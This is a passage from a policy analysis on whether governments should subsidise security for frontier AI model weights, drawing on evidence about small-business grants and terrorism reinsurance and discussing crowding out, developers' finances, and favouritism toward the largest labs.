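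Most of these studies struggled to separate the effect of the money from differences between the firms that got it and those that didn't. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) dealt with this by using the rankings from an Energy Department grant competition for small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants before knowing how many would win. Firms just above the cut-off were therefore very similar to firms just below it, so later differences between them measure the effect of the grant.

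Competitions for the first grant, worth up to $150,000, had an average of 11 applicants and 1.7 winners. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013 and found that winning raised revenue by about 15% and employment by about 19%. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier version of the 2017 article, found that winning also raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Firms did not have to contribute any money of their own, yet on average the small grants did not crowd out private capital.

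Larger grants, of about $1 million, did much less. They led to some more patents but had no measurable effect on the firms' growth. Nearly 40% of the firms that won the first grant never applied for the second, and a disproportionate share of these had already attracted venture capital. Howell writes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that awards do seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them.

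Her explanation is that grants work when a firm has a good project and cannot raise the money for it. A European study with the same design, by Santoleri et al., supports this. It found that the grant money itself helped firms, while firms that received only an official mark of quality did no better than before.

Frontier developers are very different from these firms. Applicants had to have fewer than 500 employees, and many were struggling to find investors. Howell's results are good evidence for paying small suppliers to turn the government's anti-tampering techniques into products, as Nevo proposes, but they are a reason to expect crowding out if a leading lab received the same kind of grant. Her method also can't detect whether the prospect of a grant delayed private spending, because the losing firms had waited for the competition just as the winners had.

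### Terrorism insurance

Insurance is a closer test of moral hazard, because the state pays after a loss. After the attacks of September 2001, terrorism insurance was hard to find at almost any price. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which made the government a reinsurer, meaning an insurer of insurance companies. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes the act as a temporary measure to calm the market and give insurers time to build their own capacity.

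An insurer first pays its losses up to a deductible, and the Treasury then pays a share of the rest. With a deductible of $200 million and a federal share of 80%, an insurer with $1 billion of losses would pay $360 million and the Treasury $640 million.

The US terrorism risk insurance program was meant to be temporary but has lasted for more than two decades. The Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*, an opinion article that supports another renewal, says Congress has renewed it four times and that it now runs until the end of 2027. Critics have long suspected that the program holds back private cover. Insurance Journal (2014) argued that private reinsurers were ready to take on more risk and that the government should not crowd them out. PropertyCasualty360 (2014) reported that an official study that year found that making insurers bear more of the losses would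 not reduce the supply of cover, but that insurers disputed this.

Private cover has since become cheaper. *Buyer's Market* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that prices for terrorism-only policies fell by an average of 10.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and that insurers could offer more than $2 billion of such cover. But a broker quoted there pointed out that the United States had not had a terrorism loss large enough to move the market in 25 years. Low prices after a quiet period are weak evidence of what insurers would charge if they had to bear a catastrophe alone.

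Federal auditors concluded that without the programme, insurers would probably limit cover or leave some markets (GAO 2025). They also warned that raising deductibles or insurers' share of losses could make cover scarcer or more expensive. Part of this evidence came from the industry, which benefits from the programme. Still, it suggests that the government mostly covers extreme losses that private insurers would not, and has replaced private money mainly for smaller losses, if at all.

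None of this shows whether building owners take fewer precautions because their insurers have federal support, which is the most important question for AI labs. Such support could weaken a developer's incentive to buy defences. Suppose defences costing $1 billion would cut its risk of theft by 15 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, the defences would save it an expected $1.5 billion, so it would buy them. If the government agreed to cover all losses above the first $4 billion, the expected saving would fall to $0.6 billion, and the developer would not buy them. It would have to bear at least the first $6.7 billion of losses for the defences to be worth buying.

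Interest in public insurance for AI may grow anyway. Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). The Washington think tank FDD (2026) has asked the Treasury to recommend a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risks. It argues that the terrorism programme doesn't suit these risks because terrorist acts probably account for only a fraction of the cyber losses that companies want to insure.

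Reinsurance would be a poor way to protect model weights even with a high deductible. It cannot get a stolen copy back, and it pays nothing for a theft that the developer never notices.

### Whether the developers need the money

The small firms Howell studied lacked money, but the leading developers can raise more of it than any other companies have. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $100 billion in November through the largest public share offering in history and an accompanying private sale.

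OpenAI's position is less certain because it does not publish accounts. The September article *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) attributes its figure to unnamed sources. *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* (Gulf News), also citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI later told investors its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September.

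| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Costs at that rate for a year | About $70 billion | About $84 billion |
| $3 billion of defences, as a share of a year's costs | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| A third of a year's costs | About $23 billion | About $28 billion |

The last three rows follow from the first two. The revenue figures are not strictly comparable because the companies have historically counted revenue differently (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Nobody has published a reliable price for SL5, so the $3 billion comes from the invented example and the last row uses Ladish's guess.

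OpenAI and Anthropic could both afford security at a cost of $3 billion. OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue, but in November investors were still buying its shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and $3 billion is about a three-hundredth of that.

Security would be a serious burden at $23 billion a year. Ten years of that spending would equal about a quarter of Anthropic's computing commitments, $69.8 billion of which is due within a year. Anthropic could find the money for a few years but would have to give up computing power that its rivals were buying.

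A company that can afford better security may still be unwilling to pay for it, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Anthropic has unusual freedom to choose how much to spend, because its co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a trust elects four of its seven directors. The new public shareholders therefore cannot force it to cut security to raise profits, though the arrangement doesn't require it to spend more.

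The argument that developers cannot afford security is weak at present, except perhaps for the most expensive versions of SL5. But their finances could change quickly, because both companies depend on investors who expect very fast growth. If developers can afford security but are unwilling to pay for it, a legal duty or a fine could also solve the problem, and the company and its customers would bear the cost.

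Only the state can supply some of what a lab needs, such as secret intelligence, but it could still charge for this help, as it charges nuclear plants for inspections. The test attacks on five developers, estimated earlier to cost up to $200 million a year in total, would cost each developer up to $40 million, well under a thousandth of Anthropic's annual costs. Fees would let agencies hire and train people without waiting for Congress to increase their budgets, though the supply of specialists would still take time to grow.

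### Ways to keep companies spending

Matching works best when it covers only spending above a baseline. The company still pays half the price of anything it buys, so it has a reason to avoid waste. But a match encourages companies to relabel ordinary spending as security spending. Howell and her colleagues found similar relabeling with American state tax credits for people who invest in start-ups. Recorded investments of this kind rose by about 18%, but there was no sign of more jobs or more new high-tech firms, partly because people had claimed the credits for stakes they would have bought anyway, often in their own or a relative's company.

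A deductible can apply to spending as well as losses. The government could pay nothing until a developer had spent a fixed amount, perhaps enough to reach SL3, and then pay most of any further cost. This sets the same baseline for everyone, so no company can gain by misreporting its past spending. The government would still overpay a developer that had planned to go well beyond SL3, and the deductible might be too high for a company that had barely started on security.

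Payment on test results deals with moral hazard more directly. The government would pay only after its own specialists had tried and failed to copy a set of dummy weights, and would pay again after each later test the developer passed. A developer that installed good equipment and then let staff ignore the rules would lose the next payment. Testing does not prevent crowding out, however, because a developer that would have passed without help collects the same money as one that improved. The government would also need a baseline, for example by paying only for results better than the developer achieved before the programme.

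Developers would gain nothing by delaying security work if the match covered all eligible work from the day officials announced the programme, even if payment came a year later. Rumours before the announcement could still cause delay, so officials would do better to announce the terms early and avoid a long public debate about whether past spending will count.

Funding only shared research carries the least risk of replacing private money, because companies have little reason to pay for it themselves. Some firms may still drop their own projects if they expect the government to publish the results. The effect of funding also depends on how officials choose projects. When the US Air Force let small firms propose any technology they thought it might need, winning an award increased patents, venture investment and the military's use of the technology. Awards for tightly specified products had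 no measurable effect on any of these.

The main drawback of funding research is that it takes time. David and colleagues describe work on American drug companies by Andrew Toole, who co-wrote their review. He found that a 10% larger stock of public basic research led to about 5% more private research investment, but only after six to eight years. Security tools may reach companies sooner than discoveries in basic biology reach drug makers. Even so, a government that wants SL5 within two or three years would have to pay for some installation as well as research, and installation is where it most risks paying for what a developer would have bought itself.

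## Whether public funding favours the largest developers

When public money replaces a developer's own security spending, the developer can spend more on computing and staff, and a rival that gets no help falls behind. A subsidy meant only to protect model weights can therefore strengthen the few companies that already lead the market. But strict security rules without a subsidy may favour the same companies, because they can most easily afford to comply.

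### The same bill for a large and a small developer

Suppose a required level of security costs any developer $1 billion a year. One developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's reported rate in September 2026, and another has $2 billion.

| Policy | Larger developer pays | Smaller developer pays | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public help | $1 billion (2% of revenue) | $1 billion (50%) | Nothing |
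| Government pays 80% for the larger developer only | $0.2 billion (0.4%) | $1 billion (50%) | $0.8 billion |
| Government pays 80% for both | $0.2 billion (0.4%) | $0.2 billion (10%) | $1.6 billion |
| Government pays whatever exceeds 2% of revenue | $1 billion (2%) | $0.04 billion (2%) | $0.96 billion |

A subsidy gives its recipient a financial advantage mainly through crowding out, when public money replaces what the developer would have spent on security anyway. If the larger developer would have bought $1 billion of security without help, an 80% subsidy frees $800 million for other uses, twice the estimated cost of a large training run in 2024. If it would have bought no extra security without help, the subsidy frees no cash, and the developer has to add $200 million of its own.

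The example probably overstates the burden on the smaller developer. If investors have given it $10 billion to build a new model, the security bill is 10% of that. Some security costs also grow with the number of buildings and staff. If half of the larger developer's bill were proportional to revenue, the smaller one would still face a heavy burden of $0.52 billion, or 26% of its revenue.

AI development already favours large companies for a similar reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that a model costs a lot to develop but little to run for each query, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. Security adds another large upfront cost.

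A small company can also become a leader quickly. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's reported revenue exceeded OpenAI's. Spending $1 billion on security in 2024 would have taken about two and a half times Anthropic's revenue that year, so requiring it might have held the company back.

### Government approval and the power to set standards

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the government demand safe and secure AI when it buys. It notes that suppliers could then advertise the government's trust to cautious business customers. This could be worth a lot, because people in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue, and those customers struggle to compare the risks of different models themselves.

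Such an advantage is a fair reward for good security if any developer can apply for approval. But if officials invite only a few companies into a programme, an equally secure rival cannot earn the same approval. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials restricting access to frontier models to selected groups of trusted partners. He accepts that the security risks are real but calls for solutions that distribute some power instead of only concentrating it.

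Companies in a government programme may also help write the rules for everyone else. Truthout's commentary *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that government-backed management of frontier AI could make a small circle of companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic have already contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Their expertise is needed to write it, but their employers could meet an expensive standard more easily than a new company could.

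A temporary subsidy could favour today's leading developers even after it ends. A government might pay them to reach SL4, conclude from their success that SL4 is achievable, and then require it of every developer. Companies that entered the market after the subsidy ended would have to pay the full cost themselves.

### Why spreading the money widely could waste it

Suppose a government has $5 billion to spend on security, and that protecting one developer against attacks by a state costs $1 billion. The government could protect five developers, or it could give fifty developers $100 million each and perhaps protect none of them against a state. Most of the fifty would have no model weights worth a state's effort to steal.

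In May 2025, a former OpenAI board member told Congress that the government had a critical interest in protecting the trade secrets of the leading AI companies. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* gives examples of frontier AI models from only five companies: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It also says the government needs to monitor what these companies build. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the small number of firms makes this easier, because the government could oversee them without massively increasing its own capacity.

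A small company can have a model as good as the leading developers', and excluding it from public funding would give spies an easier target. Security already varies between developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

Helping such a company would benefit both security and competition. The two aims conflict only over small developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Paying to bring those developers to SL5 would waste public money, and requiring them to pay for it themselves would drive some out of business for little benefit.

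### How concentrated the market is

CNAS says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the race to build the most capable models, with Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also competing. New companies struggle to enter because they need huge amounts of computing power and researchers who earn enormous salaries.

CNAS thinks the most likely future is a market with a few strong competitors and no permanently dominant company. One company could still pull far ahead if its AI learned to improve itself. Companies that copy the leaders cheaply could instead make the market more competitive, though some of them may depend on distillation.

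Concentrating AI development in a single leading company could make it easier to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or hostile states. But society might depend on that company so heavily that the government could no longer regulate it, a problem CNAS calls "too big to fail". In a crowded market, companies may refuse to pay for safety measures that their rivals avoid. CNAS cites reports that safeguards account for 5% to 16% of the computing cost of running leading models.

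The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds evidence of real competition among developers of language models, including falling prices and repeated changes in technological leadership. But it expects the risks to competition to grow, because a few companies control much of the computing power, data and skilled labour. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that waiting too long to support competition could entrench large technology companies.

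None of this work measures the effect of a security subsidy. The market became concentrated without one, largely because computing is expensive. A $1 billion security grant is small compared with Anthropic's computing commitments of nearly $900 billion. Such a grant would do little to change competition among the top companies, but it could influence whether a smaller company tries to join them.

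### The 2024 argument against national champions

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) argues against relying on "national champions", dominant companies that a country counts on to compete with its rivals. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research programme at Vanderbilt University, published the paper.

They expect companies that face little competition and no rules on market structure to innovate less and abuse their power. A government that depends on one supplier may have to accept its prices and conditions. The supplier could also withhold an important service because its leaders disagree with government policy. They give the example of Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine.

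Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the government build its own data centres, hire AI experts and develop some models. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. Cloud companies and chip makers might have to stay separate from model developers, and would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

Opponents such as Mark Zuckerberg argue that breaking up American technology companies would help China. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T, whose Bell Labs produced many famous inventions, was a heavily regulated monopoly. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, objects in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers like theirs often misunderstand the industry and rely on outdated ideas.

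The paper does not discuss paying to secure model weights, but its argument about dependence also applies to such funding. If the government helps secure only one lab and then moves sensitive work there, the government will find it harder to change suppliers.

Events since 2024 have partly supported Sitaraman and Pascal's argument. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, as they had feared a supplier might. But the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and had agreements with eight other companies to put AI on classified networks. Competition gave the Pentagon much of the independence that Sitaraman and Pascal wanted from public ownership.

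Public ownership of a frontier lab also looks less affordable now. In 2024, there were doubts that a budget request of $455 million was enough for a planned Energy Department AI programme. That request covered a single year, whereas Anthropic's commitments cover many, but the gap between the amounts is still very large. A secure data centre that several developers rent would be a more realistic public project.

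Governments have also become more involved in the industry, as the American stake in Intel shows. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a later paper, co-written by Sitaraman, that presents case studies from nine countries and distinguishes four approaches: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, "state-corporate fusion" and public options. A security subsidy could take any of these forms, but the government would have more control over competition if it owned the secure facility than if it paid each lab separately.

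### Developers that publish their weights

Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the debate over open and closed models, but that debate matters for a security subsidy. Open-weight developers would need the subsidy much less, because they publish the model weights it would protect.

Open-weight developers still need some protection before publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that they release more capable models in stages, with controlled environments where researchers can use a model without getting its weights. During this period, an attacker could steal the weights, or alter them so that everyone who later downloaded the model would get the altered version. An open-weight developer could therefore reasonably ask for help with security, but keeping its weights secret would be useful only until their release.

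A subsidy that covers only the extra cost of protecting secret weights does not put open-weight developers at a disadvantage, because they don't have that cost. It favours closed developers if it pays for security they would have bought anyway, or if government approval brings them customers. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns against government policies that favour one kind of model over the other.

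*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and cannot guarantee that users will leave the safeguards in place. A funding programme that required either would exclude them.

Open-weight models also limit what a subsidy can achieve, because closed models are only a few months ahead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports a British government estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, and adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

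According to an analysis cited by CNAS, open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost about 90% less than comparable closed models. CNAS wants the United States to support its own open-weight developers so that it does not leave this market to China. Such support would not necessarily help small companies, since Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first to sign a public letter in favour of open weights in July 2026.

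Open-weight developers may gain from defence work instead. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that military and intelligence agencies need open weights so that they can inspect and control the model and no supplier can switch it off. Open weights do have these advantages, but the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI and Google show that it is also willing to use closed models.

Leading labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A government could attach the same condition to security funding, so that it would pay to protect a lab's newest model while competitors got access to a less advanced one. The Manhattan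 Institute admits that few models would be good enough to compete with China's, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' trade secrets.

### How the European Union would test a subsidy

The European Union generally forbids member states to distort competition by subsidising particular companies, but allows exceptions. The European Commission decides whether a subsidy qualifies for one. The United States has no equivalent general check on federal subsidies.

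In August 2024, the European Commission let Germany give €5 billion to a chip factory in Dresden, a joint venture of TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The table applies the main tests from the Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024) to a hypothetical AI security subsidy.

| Test | Dresden factory | AI security subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the money change what the company does? | The owners would not have built the factory without it | It would fail for security the developer already planned to buy, but could pass for SL5 |
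| Is the amount the minimum needed? | The aid covers a proven funding gap | In the earlier example, the limit would be about $1.5 billion of the $3 billion cost |
| Does it limit harm to competitors? | Any customer can order chips, and smaller firms and universities get special access | A shared data centre could pass more easily than guards at one lab |
| Does the public share unexpected gains? | The company shares profits above current expectations with Germany | Security earns no separate profit, so the developer could return money if the work cost less than expected |

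The funding-gap test directly limits crowding out, but it is as hard to apply as a spending baseline because officials must rely on the company's own account of its plans.

These tests do not prevent large companies from getting most of the money. The European Commission had previously approved about €14.2 billion in chip aid under the same principles, according to *Commission approves €76 million German State aid for first-of-a-kind semiconductor testing equipment* (2026). More than a third of that was for the Dresden factory. The Commission accepted a large payment to established companies partly because others could use the factory.

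### Ways to limit favouritism

A government could offer help to every developer whose model passes a set level of capability. This would include a small developer with a dangerous model and exclude a large company with an ordinary one. But testing the finished model would come too late to protect its weights during training, so officials would also have to consider how much computing power a developer planned to use. They would need to publish the main criteria and let rejected companies appeal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that AI policy should avoid disadvantaging cautious labs or creating regulators that concentrate power in a few companies. A public test of capability would serve both aims better than privately inviting selected companies.

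Size limits work less well. The telephone programme excluded carriers with more than 10 million customers, but a similar rule for AI could exclude the labs that spies most want to reach. Reducing the subsidy as revenue rises would be better. Officials would have to update the figures often and count the revenue of parent companies, because otherwise a large company could apply through a small subsidiary.

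Competitive bidding can favour large companies too. Suppose defences that cost $1 billion are worth $800 million to a large developer and $100 million to a small one. The large developer would accept a subsidy of $200 million, while the small one would need $900 million. A government that chose the lowest bid would pay the large developer, even if both had equally dangerous models. Bidding is more useful for choosing who builds a shared facility, since construction and cloud companies can compete for the work without leaving any lab unprotected.

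A shared facility also reduces the fixed-cost problem. If its security cost $1 billion a year and the two developers in the first example paid according to use, the smaller one would pay $100 million for using 10% of it, which is 5% of its revenue instead of 50%. The operator should not develop its own models, and it should have to offer equal terms to every qualified customer. Germany's €76 million grant to a chip-testing company, chosen through an open call for projects, similarly requires the company to make part of its facility available to start-ups and academic laboratories. But one break-in at a shared AI facility could expose several developers' weights, as it could in a single national project, so the operator would have to keep them separate.

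Published security research is open to every developer, but large labs would benefit first because they have more engineers who can apply the results. Nevo's plan to have suppliers turn government techniques into finished products would reduce this advantage.
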